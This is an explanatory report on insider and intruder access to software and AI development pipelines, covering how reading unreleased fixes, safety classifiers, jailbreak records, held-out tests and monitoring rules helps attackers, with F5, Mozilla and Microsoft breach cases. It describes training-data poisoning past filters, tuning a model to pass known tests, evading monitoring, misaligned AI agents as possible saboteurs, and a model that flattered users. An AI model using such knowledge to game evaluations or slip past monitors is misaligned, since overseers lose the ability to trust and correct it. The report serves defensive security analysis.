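# Insider compromise of AI development pipelines and the leaking of later safety fixes

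## What is an update channel, and who counts as an insider?

Developers release corrected versions of software as they and others find mistakes, for as long as anyone maintains the product. A product's build pipeline is the set of systems that turn source code, data and configuration into a release. Its update channel is the route by which new code, settings or, for an AI product, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) travel from the developer to the running system. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned in *Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (2023) that software supply chains and build systems attract attackers.

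Someone who steals a copy of an AI model gets the version that exists at the time, while someone with lasting access to the development pipeline can also receive later fixes. A fix is any change that removes a weakness, such as a code patch, a retrained model, a new filter, or a new monitoring rule. How much that person could see or alter depends on the path a fix takes and who has access to it along the way.

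### One fix, from bug report to running system

In a hypothetical example, a company sells a chat assistant and uses a small program to check every file that users upload for forbidden material before it reaches the model. An outside tester notices that the program ignores the later pages of very long documents and reports this to the company.

The company first records the problem. An employee opens a ticket in the bug tracker, attaches the tester's example and confirms that it works. The tracker therefore contains directions for getting past the check before anyone has repaired anything.

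An engineer edits the program and submits the change to the source control system, which stores every version along with who wrote it and when. A colleague reads and approves the change, automated tests run, and the change is merged into the main copy. Next, the build platform, a set of machines that few employees access directly, fetches that exact version, adds the outside libraries the program depends on and assembles an installable package. A careful company also has the platform write a provenance record, a signed statement of which source, build system and settings produced the release. The next step is code signing, which adds a cryptographic signature showing which key approved the package and that the package has not changed since.

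The company uploads the package to a download server, and the customer's machine handles the remaining steps. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification that grew out of research into security flaws in Linux package managers, sets out those steps. The machine periodically checks for updates using signed lists that give each file's size and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. To get an update, it downloads the file, compares it with the list, and only then passes it to the application. A customer who postpones the installation keeps the old weakness. The exposure window runs from when an attacker learns of a weakness until the user's system is repaired. For an attacker who could read the bug tracker, it would have opened on the day the employee filed the ticket.

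Attackers have tampered at most of these stages. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification for protecting the path from source to package, lists known cases. A contractor with access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, added a change that redirected funds to the contractor. Intruders broke into the PHP programming language's own source server and inserted two malicious changes. Attackers compromised the build platform at the software firm SolarWinds. At Codecov, which makes tools for testing code, attackers used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where customers downloaded their files. Code review would not have stopped the last two attacks, because the tampering happened after the review stage. SLSA version 1.1 set levels of protection only for the build. The current version, 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November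 2025, added levels for how people write, review and manage the source.

### What an AI company updates

The story above holds for an AI company's ordinary software. But suppose the tester had reported that the model itself gives a dangerous answer when a user asks in a roundabout way. There is no faulty line of code to edit. The company can train a safety classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and answers, to catch the case. It can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions the developer places before every conversation. It can write a monitoring rule so that staff at least learn who is trying to get the answer. Or it can retrain the model on new examples, replacing its weights. It may well do all four, at different speeds and through different teams, and each repair leaves its own description of the weakness somewhere in the company's systems.

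Many of these changes happen on the developer's own servers and never reach a customer's machine. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case. On 25 April 2025 the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, found that it flattered users and encouraged their worst impulses, and began to withdraw it on 28 April. Users had nothing to install for either the update or its withdrawal. In a commentary with the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes that the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o had gone through five major updates since its launch. Updating this way means no customer can lag behind, but it doesn't help before release or with copies of a model that run on somebody else's hardware.

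An AI product can be changed through several separate routes, as Anthropic's troubles in the spring of 2026 show. For six weeks, users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, complained of falling quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the problems to three unrelated changes to the product around the model, whose weights stayed the same. One change, on 4 March, lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another was an instruction in the system prompt to be less wordy, which Anthropic added on 16 April and removed on 20 April. Each change affected a different share of the traffic on its own schedule, and Anthropic says that neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. The company took weeks to trace the causes, even though they were honest mistakes that nobody was trying to hide.

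A reviewer could read the engineer's changed lines in the file checker and see what they did, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. The closest equivalent to source code is the training data and recipe, and a training run is the closest equivalent to a build. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that poisoned training examples can bias a model without leaving an obvious mark in the finished product. Training is also not deterministic, so an auditor who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play. After training, a developer can hash the approved weights and periodically check that its servers are running exactly those weights, but during training the weights change too often to have a fixed reference to check against.

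New models also spend time inside the company before anyone else sees them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the risks of this period, cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was available internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April.

### Reading the pipeline and changing it

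Security engineers distinguish between a loss of confidentiality, where someone reads information without permission, and a loss of integrity, where someone changes it without permission. An intruder who copies the ticket about the file checker has broken confidentiality. If the intruder edits the checker so that it lets certain files through, they have broken integrity and also installed a backdoor, a hidden change that gives someone access or influence the owner did not approve.

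The two software specifications, SLSA and TUF, are mainly about tampering. SLSA divides integrity into source integrity and build integrity. Source integrity means that the code reflects what its producer intended, went through the expected process and was not modified after acceptance. Build integrity means that the package was built from the correct, unmodified sources using the producer's own recipe. Availability is a secondary aim of SLSA, and secrecy is not an aim. TUF explicitly leaves exposure of an update's contents out of scope. That is sensible for open-source software, whose code anyone may read, but it means that a company could follow both specifications fully and an intruder could still read every fix it made.

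Banerjee and Aarne argue that AI security has paid some attention to confidentiality, chiefly through a RAND report on securing model weights, but too little to integrity. Most of the attention to confidentiality concerns the theft of weights. Daily tickets, classifier updates and monitoring rules are a different kind of secret, and Banerjee and Aarne describe the protection of algorithmic secrets as significantly underdeveloped.

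Parts of that stream are secrecy-dependent safeguards, which lose much of their value once an attacker has read them. Filters that remove poisoned material from training data are a good example, because an attacker who knows how a filter works can prepare data that passes it. *AI Integrity* opens with a fictional scenario, set in 2028, in which foreign operatives obtain the credentials of several engineers and study the company's filters from inside. They then plant data that will pass the filters in public code repositories, where the next training run collects it. This lets them alter the model without permission to edit anything the company owns. Delaney and colleagues advise developers to give regulators the details of their insider defences in a confidential annex, because a public description of access rules and monitoring could similarly guide a malicious employee.

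One change can also create a lasting way to read, and this direction matters more for later fixes. If an intruder adds an account to the group that may view the source code, that account can read every later version without any further tampering. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft that goes through attacks stage by stage, describes a similar attack in which an employee of the company that hosts the source code alters the hosting software so that chosen users can bypass the review rules later. The employee makes the change once, and the bypass remains until somebody finds it.

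### Who counts as an insider

Security writers define "insider" in different ways. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, where trust means access to things the organisation values. NPSA, the British government's authority on personnel security, used a similar definition until 2023, when it adopted one that covers anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. By that definition all staff are insiders, and the dangerous few are "insider threats". A count of insiders therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses. The narrower sense is more useful for a pipeline, where an insider is a person or software agent who misuses legitimate access.

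Employees are the most obvious insiders. Banerjee and Aarne observe that junior researchers and engineers have hands-on access to training pipelines, data and weights, and that their actions are less visible than an executive's. This access lets them poison training data more precisely than an outsider could. Anyone can put poisoned text on the public web and hope that a developer collects it, but most of the data for the later stages of training comes from private sources. An employee can also inspect the filters before trying to get past them.

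A contractor may hold the same permissions as an employee, as the SushiSwap case showed. SLSA's remedy for that case is review by a second person. The employee of the code-hosting firm is also an insider, but at a supplier. If that employee misuses their position to reach the AI developer, the developer has suffered a supply-chain compromise, which is an attack through a supplier's software or service. The developer's own staff checks would not have covered that employee.

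Executives are harder to classify because they can often overrule the controls. They can present unusual access as a business need, and they may influence the internal review that should catch them. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud to support this concern. Only the Volkswagen case resembles the technical problem, since the company's engine software behaved differently under test. The other two are evidence about unchecked authority in general, and none of the three can be used to estimate how often an AI executive would tamper with a model. Any administrator who can suspend the review rule for a code repository has a lesser form of the same power.

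An outsider who logs in with a stolen account is an intruder with insider access. The source control system gives this person the same permissions as the account's owner and logs their actions under the owner's name. Vetting staff does not help against such an intruder, but limits on what each account can reach work as well as they do against an employee.

Some definitions of an insider now include AI agents. Delaney and colleagues report that models that companies use internally often have access to codebases, training infrastructure, security controls and weights, and that companies are building them into code review and security monitoring. They define insiders as employees and contractors, and treat misbehaviour by such a model as a separate threat. But the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which they quote, counts theft or sabotage by models as an insider threat.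 Martin and Mercer replace "person" with "entity" in their definition.

An agent can weaken code review even if it has no aims of its own. SLSA's draft considers a person who controls both a personal account and an automated account that is allowed to approve changes. That person can approve their own work, so a rule requiring two reviewers in practice requires only one. The draft's usual answer is to bar automated accounts from contributing or reviewing code, or to require more human reviews where they do.

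Banerjee and Aarne also try to identify likely attackers. They name four kinds in their analysis of integrity attacks on frontier models.

| Attacker | Likelihood, in the authors' judgement | Main ways in | What restrains them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-states | Most likely | Network intrusion, recruited insiders, suppliers, social engineering | Diplomatic costs, sanctions, retaliation |
| Insiders | Moderately likely | Direct access to training systems and data | Prosecution |
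| Misaligned AI agents | No rating; capable of it perhaps "in the near future" | Direct access to training systems and data | Retraining or decommissioning |
| Terrorist organisations | Moderately likely to try, less likely than states to succeed | Poisoned public data | Small budgets, limited skill, military retaliation |

Banerjee and Aarne based the ratings on their own judgement of motive, resources and track record (states have attacked industrial control systems before), and they give no incident counts or probabilities. The rows also overlap, since a government that recruits an engineer belongs in both of the first two. The entry on AI agents is probably the most outdated. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of the time likely lacked the intelligence, agency and situational awareness for such an attack, but in April 2026 Delaney and colleagues described Mythos Preview as a model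 that Anthropic kept off general sale because it could autonomously find and exploit unknown software flaws.

The ranking would also change for an attacker who only wanted to read. Banerjee and Aarne leave criminal gangs off their list of leading suspects because a corrupted model earns much less than stolen weights, stolen data or ransomware. But people who break into computers for money can immediately use advance knowledge of a weakness that customers have not yet fixed.

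## Why is lasting access worth more than a single theft?

A thief who copies an AI company's files once starts to fall behind that day. The company finds cheaper ways to train and run models, so the stolen files become poor value by comparison. It also finds and fixes weaknesses, so what the thief learned about its defences goes out of date. Access that lasts through later changes to the system avoids both problems. For an intruder who stays only a few months, keeping up with the fixes probably matters more than keeping up with the cheaper methods.

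### How fast a stolen copy ages

The first loss can be roughly estimated from past efficiency gains. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives figures for language models from 2012 to 2023. The computing power ("compute") needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly threefold a year. At that rate, someone who stole a training method and learned nothing afterwards would need about 3 times the compute of the current method after one year and 9 times after two.

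Newer estimates vary a lot. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 tests to put 179 models on a single capability scale. They assumed that capability C = k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their central values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give a factor of about 6 per year.

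The weak point is k, which Ho and colleagues could estimate from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. One family gave a much lower value than the other two, and the resulting range is 1 (no gain) to 50 times a year. When they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, they got a central figure of 9 and a range of 3 to 40.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates to get 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5 times. The most heavily used of the four concerns the compute needed to run a model at a given score on a science test, not to train one. That makes it the better guide for someone who stole model weights and has no training left to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of 2 to 6 times a year.

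| Estimate | Compute it concerns | Gain per year | Gap after two years at the central rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Reaching a fixed performance level, 2012–2023 | About 3x | About 9x |
| Ho and colleagues | Training | About 6x (1–50x) | About 36x |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running the model | About 2.5x (1.5–7.5x) | About 6x |

The gains also arrive unevenly, which an annual average hides. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attribute 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A thief who struck the month before a change like that would miss most of the gain, while an intruder who still had access would learn of the change. The gains also depend on scale. An earlier estimate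 puts ten years of progress at 22,000-fold, but the figure could be as low as 20-fold at very small scales, so a thief with little compute loses less by missing later advances.

These figures probably overstate the loss, because they assume that the thief makes no further progress after the theft. The thief can learn from other researchers' publications and may have capable engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time a stolen idea stays useful its shelf life, and they estimate that it ranges from weeks to years.

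Stolen weights also keep working after a better model comes out, so the thief can go on using them for anything they could already do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can be used immediately, without further research, whereas a method can improve many later models but only for someone with the compute, data and engineers to apply it. A criminal group might therefore be content with one copy of the weights, while a government with its own data centres has more reason to want a steady supply of methods.

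How much an intruder gains by staying depends on how long the stay lasts. In Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the incident-response firm Mandiant reports on its investigations in 2025. The median time before discovery was 14 days across all intrusions. It was 122 days for espionage, and also for cases involving North Korean IT workers. At a threefold yearly rate, 122 days of progress comes to a factor of only about 1.4. In the same four months the intruder could read every fix the company drafted. (The medians cover only intrusions that somebody found, and Kutscher describes one kind of malware that stayed in networks for nearly 400 days.)

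### Counting the days

The exposure window runs from the date an attacker learns of the weakness to the date a customer installs the fix. Suppose an engineer drafts a fix on day 0, the company releases it on day 14 and the customer installs it on day 21. An attacker who reads the drafts has 21 days to exploit the weakness, compared with 7 for one who learns of it from the release.

The second attacker, who sees the fix in draft, has a 14-day head start on the first, who sees it only at release, and customers cannot shorten it. If a customer installs the fix on the day of release, the first attacker has no time to exploit the flaw, but the second has already had 14 days. If the customer waits until 104 days after the draft, the two attackers have 90 and 104 days, so the head start makes little difference. A leak of drafts therefore does the most damage to customers who install fixes promptly,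 because they would otherwise have been safe.

Attackers also need time to turn knowledge of a weakness into a working attack. If that takes ten days, the attacker in the example who waited for the release finishes three days too late, while the one who read the drafts has 11 days left. If it takes six days, they have 1 and 15 days left, and if it takes an hour, they have almost the full 7 and 21. Building attacks faster therefore helps both attackers, but it reduces the insider's relative advantage because outsiders can use windows that were once too short for them.

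The drafts are much less useful to attackers who knew about the weakness before day 0, who learn only that they will soon be unable to exploit it. They are most useful to someone who can read about many weaknesses at once and choose among them, as intruders could at F5, a maker of network equipment.

### What a published patch already gives away

The outsider's seven days are dangerous only if a patch reveals the flaw it repairs. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) showed that patches often do. Many flaws come from a missing check on user input, which the patch adds. The check's position in the program shows where the flaw is, and its condition shows which inputs are dangerous. The researchers' software compared the original program with the patched version and searched for an input that was unsafe only in the original. It found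 one for each of five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes and in under 30 seconds in the fastest case.

Microsoft's patches took longer than that to reach people. Brumley and colleagues cite a measurement in which 80% of the machines observed took about 24 hours to check Windows Update for a new patch. Whoever received it first could in principle attack the others while they waited. The researchers concluded that defenders should assume anyone with the patch also has an exploit, a way to use the flaw.

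Within months, the security firm Errata Security objected in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) that these were not working exploits, and that the software automated only one of many steps, and only in certain cases. The criticism is fair, because Brumley and colleagues counted as an exploit any input that broke a safety rule, even if it only crashed the program, and their method covered only patches that add a check.

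AI agents can now attempt the remaining steps. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 pairs of old and patched programs, drawn from real flaws in 53 open-source projects. The agents had no source code and no description of the flaw. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6, found an input that triggered the right flaw in 88 cases and built a working exploit in 20. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 triggered the right flaw in 85 cases and built 6 exploits, while Kimi Code with Kimi K3 triggered it in 64 and built none. Codex took about two hours and cost $28 per task on average.

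To measure how much the patch itself contributed, Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex on 20 of the tasks with and without the patched program. The agent triggered the flaw in 90% of the tasks with the patched program and 55% without it, and exploited the program in 25% with it and 10% without it. The second difference is only five tasks against two, so the exact ratio means little. But they also read all 26 successful attempts by the agents and found that in 17 of them, a difference between the two versions had pointed directly to the flaw the agent then exploited.

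Another of their comparisons bears on what an intruder could learn from a bug tracker. On 50 tasks they added a written description of the flaw to the two programs. Codex did slightly worse with the description, exploiting 20% instead of 24%, and Kimi did slightly better. Once an attacker has the patch, then, a description in words may add little, and the main advantage of reading the company's tickets is getting there earlier. (A real ticket may also contain an input that triggers the flaw, which the agents did not receive.)

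Wijayadi and colleagues used old flaws and practice targets, and they ran the main experiments with the models' safeguards switched off. They did not measure how fast attackers exploit new patches in the real world.

Mandiant's figures come closer to that. In Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average time between a patch and the first exploitation falls from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means attackers were, on average, using the flaw before the patch came out. Because this is a mean, flaws exploited long before their patches can pull it down, so it does not show that every patch arrives too late. Of the groups that used one particular flaw in 2025, at least two did so before the patch and three more only after it. The patch still mattered to those three, whether or not they learned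 from it.

According to the security company Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to use fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. Rapid7 sells security products and has an interest in making threats seem urgent, but it also found that attackers exploited only about 0.8% as many flaws as vendors and researchers disclosed. Most leaked fixes would probably never lead to an attack, but an intruder who can read all of them can look for the few that would.

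### What each kind of AI fix reveals

AI companies also ship ordinary security patches. A leaked patch reveals where the flaw is and roughly how to reach it, but that knowledge is useless once every machine has the patch. Many of their other fixes, however, leave the underlying weakness in place and monitor for attempts to exploit it.

With a safety classifier, for example, the model behind it may still be able to produce the dangerous answer. Someone who reads the classifier's training examples can guess what they don't cover. Someone with a copy of the classifier can also test different wordings in private, then send the company only one that passes. Normally the company would see the failed attempts and could close the account or train on them.

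Companies also keep records of jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. A thief can immediately use any jailbreak the company hasn't fixed yet. Those it has fixed are less useful against the current model, although they may suggest variations that the fix doesn't cover.

Held-out evaluations are tests that a developer keeps out of the training data so that the model cannot have memorised the answers. Leaking one does no immediate harm, but a person who can influence training may later prepare a model for those exact questions, and its score will then look as good as ever but be meaningless. Banerjee, in an essay that uses the same fictional attack as the paper with Aarne, doubts that the backdoor in the story would go unnoticed, because it activates in all American code, often enough that testing before release would plausibly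 catch it. That is reassuring only if the attackers don't know the tests, since otherwise they could try to make the model behave well on them.

Anyone who can read a company's monitoring rules learns how much they can do without raising an alarm. If the rules cover the company's own network as well as its customers, an intruder may even learn that investigators have started looking for them. Continuing access can therefore help an intruder avoid detection and keep that access. A thief who copied the rules in March would not know which alarms the company added in June.

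A training method mostly reveals know-how. A better way to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't necessarily reveal a vulnerability in a deployed system, though the accompanying examples may, because they can list what the previous model got wrong. Know-how is also hard to keep secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some valuable techniques can be explained in a few sentences, and that one could leak through an overheard phone call.

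### Should a good defence survive being known?

Many cryptographers would consider defences that depend on secrecy weak. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century Dutch cryptographer, held that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, a classifier that fails once an attacker has read its training examples was a poor defence from the start.

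The principle works well in ordinary software. Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the 20 programs that Codex had exploited, this time with standard protections whose workings are public. Codex still found 15 of the flaws but exploited only two. One of these protections places a random number next to memory that an attacker might overwrite, and stops the program if the number changes. Codex had information about how this worked, but in one case where its earlier attack had succeeded, it still could not get past the protection because the program generated a new number for every connection. The comparison is imperfect because Codex's results vary from run to run and some attempts failed for unrelated technical reasons.

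A classifier has no key that can simply be changed. Its secret is the whole pattern of what it lets through, and to replace that pattern the company has to collect new examples and train again. The secret of a held-out test is its questions. Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason not to rely on these secrecy-dependent safeguards alone, but they are still worth using because developers don't have a published design that does the same job equally well. It makes sense to treat their details somewhat like a key, by letting few people read them and planning how to replace them.

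### What if the model never leaves the developer's machines?

Many companies serve their best models only from their own computers. Someone who stole the weights of such a model would receive no updates, because there is no download to intercept. This is part of why a stolen copy becomes outdated. The thief wouldn't want some of the updates anyway, such as filters that block misuse, because they would only restrict the thief's own use.

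But an intruder who is still inside the company doesn't depend on a download. Users of a centrally run service have nothing to install, so everyone in the earlier example now has the fix on day 14. An attacker who waits for the release then has no time to exploit the weakness, down from 7 days, while one who reads the drafts still has 14 days, down from 21. Users remain exposed only to people who learned of the weakness early, including anyone reading the company's files.

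An intruder might also try to steal each new version of the weights, but these files are very large, and egress limits, which cap how much data may leave a network, can make copying them slow. A monitoring rule or a bug report may be only a page of text, so those limits are less likely to slow its theft.

### Can a leaked safety method do good?

Some safety methods help people even when a thief uses them, for example by making a model less likely to mislead its users or accidentally damage their files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. They argue that a rival who obtained this method before its inventors published it could have made every later model more useful and better aligned with what people want.

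They count that as an advantage for the rival, which it is, but it would also have benefited the rival's users. The same method improves a model's safety and its commercial value, so calling it safety research doesn't settle whether its spread is welcome. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no side on the wider question of whether society gains or loses when general improvements to AI spread, which they describe as highly contested.

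The objection is strongest for methods that prevent accidents, because a thief has good reason to use them. It is much weaker for methods that prevent misuse, because a thief who wants help with a weapon will leave out the training that makes a model refuse. Even then, the leak need not make the developer's own model less safe, as long as the method works when people know about it.

### Which fixes lose value when they leak

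A leak can reduce a security patch's value only between the first draft and the time users have installed it. It can reduce the value of classifier details, unrepaired jailbreaks, held-out tests, monitoring rules and training-data filters for as long as the company keeps using them, and a company that doesn't know about the leak has no particular reason to replace them. Leaked training methods lose much of their commercial value but usually little of their safety value.

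After a single theft, a company that works out what the thief took can retrain the classifier, write new tests and change the alarms, and the thief will know none of the new details. If the intruder still has access, the replacements leak as well.

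## Have intruders read a vendor's fixes before its customers got them?

At least three software vendors (F5, Mozilla and Microsoft) have had intruders read their internal records about unrepaired flaws. Only Mozilla has publicly linked an attack on its users to what an intruder read. Microsoft also tells selected security firms about its fixes before release, and in 2012 it found that one of those firms had broken its confidentiality agreement.

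### F5's source code and list of flaws

F5 is a Seattle company whose BIG-IP products sit in front of an organisation's servers, spread traffic among them and control who may connect. F5 described the intrusion in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On 9 August 2025 it learned that hackers working for a state had broken into its systems. The hackers had long-term access to the environment where F5 develops BIG-IP and to the platform where its engineers keep technical notes. They copied parts of the source code and information about undisclosed flaws that F5 was still working on.

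F5 told the public on 15 October, 67 days after it found out. The US Justice Department had decided on 12 September that a delay was warranted. F5 released patches on the day of the announcement, and according to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2025-037* (2025), the flaws the hackers had read about had no patch until then. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts 44 newly catalogued flaws in the October update, but that is the whole quarterly batch, and F5 did not say in its filing how many appeared in the stolen files. A week later, in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), F5's security chief wrote only that the updates dealt with high-severity flaws in the information the hackers had accessed.

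F5 did not say when the hackers copied the files either. If the hackers last saw the files on 9 August, they still had 67 days before any customer could install a patch. CISA could only try to shorten the exposure after the patches came out. Its emergency directive, reproduced in full in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN703* (2025), gave US civilian agencies until 22 October to update the main products and one week from release to install every later F5 update.

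Other customers had no such deadline. By 22 October F5 had counted 24,000 downloads of the new versions, while Lowenstein Sandler cites internet scans that found more than 260,000 exposed F5 systems. These figures don't give a patching rate, because a customer can install one download on many machines.

The hackers may have been inside for nearly two years. According to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal (2025), people F5 had briefed said the hackers broke in during late 2023 through F5's own software, which its staff had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet. The hackers then did almost nothing for more than a year. One of these people described this as a common way to outlast company logs, which many firms delete after about a year because they are expensive to keep. The story also cites unnamed people who attribute the intrusion to Chinese state-backed hackers. A Chinese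 official called the accusation groundless, and F5's filing names no country.

The quiet year may weaken F5's reassurances. The company has no evidence that anyone changed its source code or its build and release systems, and two security firms, NCC Group and IOActive, supported that finding. But when F5 announced the breach, the firms were still reviewing the remaining code and build components, according to Help Net Security's *F5 data breach* (2025). The security chief also said he knew of no exploitation, but he described that statement as based on "available logs". Nobody has reported that F5 lost its early logs, but if it did, investigators would have had little chance of seeing what the hackers did first.

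*Serious F5 Breach*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes a passage saying that the hackers took control of the part of the network that F5 uses to create and distribute updates. F5's filing confirms that they had access to the development environment, but not that they controlled distribution. The theft of code and flaw information is well established. It is less certain that the hackers could alter updates, and there is no public evidence that they did.

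### Did anyone use what they took from F5?

In October 2025, F5 knew of no attack that had used the stolen information, and NHS England Digital (2025) quoted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying it had no indication that the breach had affected any customer's network.

The October patches did not end the danger, because the hackers also had source code. Patching removes the flaws on a stolen list, but most of the stolen code remains in the product for years. CISA warned in its directive that the hackers could find flaws F5 didn't know about by reading the code and watching the program run. The suspected group has a record of doing this. F5 sent its customers a guide to finding Brickstorm, a type of malware, and according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Mandiant has described the hackers behind Brickstorm as stealing technology companies' source code, searching it for bugs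 and using those bugs to break into the companies' customers.

In March 2026 one of the October flaws turned out to be much worse than F5 had thought. The flaw, CVE-2025-53521, is in Access Policy Manager, the BIG-IP component that checks who may reach an organisation's applications. NCSC New Zealand's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026) records that F5 had classed it as a way to crash the system, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. After receiving new information, F5 raised the score to 9.8 because an attacker could use the flaw to run code on the device without logging in. CISA confirmed that attackers were doing so.

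F5 had said in October that it knew of no undisclosed flaws that were critical or allowed remote code execution. F5 presumably believed this, but it had misjudged a flaw it was patching that same day. Customers who relied on the original score had less reason to hurry. The October patches worked, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) notes that customers who installed them quickly might have escaped. F5 did not say when the attacks began, so some may have come before the patch.

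The public evidence doesn't establish that the hackers found this flaw in F5's files and used it. F5 has not said that the flaw was in the stolen files, and nobody has shown that the people exploiting it also broke into F5.

The same caution applies to another flaw in Access Policy Manager, which F5 patched on 22 September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *F5 fixes actively exploited zero-day flaw in BIG-IP APM*, reports that attackers were already using it and that more than 15,000 installations were reachable from the internet. Stolen source code would help someone find a flaw like this, but BIG-IP is a popular target anyway, so one more exploited flaw is weak evidence that anyone used the stolen code. SC Media's *F5 patches critical zero-day flaw exploited in BIG-IP APM* describes the new attackers as unknown, and notes that Mandiant had linked a separate group, which it believes operates from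 China, to attacks through a BIG-IP flaw catalogued in 2023.

### Mozilla's restricted bug reports

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published a fuller count. Most of its bug tracker, Bugzilla, is open to the public, but Mozilla restricts reports of serious security flaws until it has fixed them. Mozilla disclosed in *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) and an accompanying FAQ that someone had got into the account of a user with access to the restricted reports. The user had used the same password on another website, which was also breached. Mozilla confirmed that the intruder had access as early as September 2014 and found some signs of access from September 2013.

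The intruder opened 185 restricted reports. Of these, 110 were restricted for reasons unrelated to security, 22 concerned minor security problems and 53 concerned severe flaws. Mozilla had released fixes for 43 of the severe flaws before the intruder read about them, so those reports were of little use against anyone with an up-to-date browser.

That left ten severe flaws that the intruder knew about before users could get the fix:

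| Time from the intruder reading the report to Mozilla's fix | Severe flaws |
|---|---|
| Less than 7 days | 2 |
| 7 to 36 days | 5 |
| 131, 157 and 335 days | 3 |

Most of the intruder's advantage came from three slow fixes. Someone who keeps checking a bug tracker can see which reports are still open, even though they can't predict which fixes will be slow.

Mozilla believes that the intruder used one of the ten flaws. In early August 2015 a Firefox user noticed an advertisement on a Russian news site that exploited a flaw in the browser's PDF viewer to search visitors' computers for certain files and upload them. Mozilla released a fix on 6 August, less than 36 days after the intruder read the report of the flaw. It had no data indicating that anyone exploited the other nine, but acknowledged that this was technically possible. By 27 August it had fixed every flaw the intruder was known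 to have read about.

This is the best public example of the whole sequence, from a stolen report to an attack on users before the fix, but Mozilla inferred the connection. It knew that the intruder had read the report and that an attack then used the same flaw, but someone else could have found the flaw independently. The attack became known because one user happened to notice it.

### Microsoft's internal bug database

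Microsoft had a similar intrusion earlier but did not announce what had happened to its bug records. Joseph Menn of Reuters reported the breach more than four years later in *Microsoft responded quietly after detecting secret database hack in 2013* (2017), based on interviews with five former employees. The bug database described critical, unfixed flaws in some of the most widely used software, including Windows. The former employees said that little more than a password had protected it.

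Microsoft discovered the intrusion in early 2013, when the same hacking group also broke into Apple, Facebook and Twitter. In February, it said publicly that the hackers had infected a small number of its computers and that it had no evidence of harm to customer data, but it did not mention the bug database. The former employees told Menn that Microsoft fixed the flaws, probably within months, and afterwards separated the database from the main corporate network.

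Microsoft also tried to find out whether anyone had used the stolen information by comparing the flaws in the database with attacks on other organisations around that time. Some of the flaws were used in later attacks, but Microsoft concluded that the attackers could have learned of them elsewhere. Three of the former employees thought Microsoft had too little data to be sure. It had relied partly on crash reports that computers send automatically, and a skilled attacker's tools may not crash anything.

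Finding the same flaw in the database and in an attack doesn't show that one led to the other, especially when many people study the product. But a search that mainly catches clumsy attacks would tend to miss a group capable of breaking into Microsoft. In this case, the evidence for the theft comes from former employees' accounts, and the hackers are only suspected of using what they took.

### Telling security firms in advance

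Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft has since 2008 given selected security firms technical details of flaws before it releases the patches. The firms use the details to write rules that let their antivirus programs and firewalls recognise an attack, which gives customers some protection until they install the patch. But a member firm that passes the details to attackers gives them the same advantage they would get by breaking into Microsoft's bug tracker.

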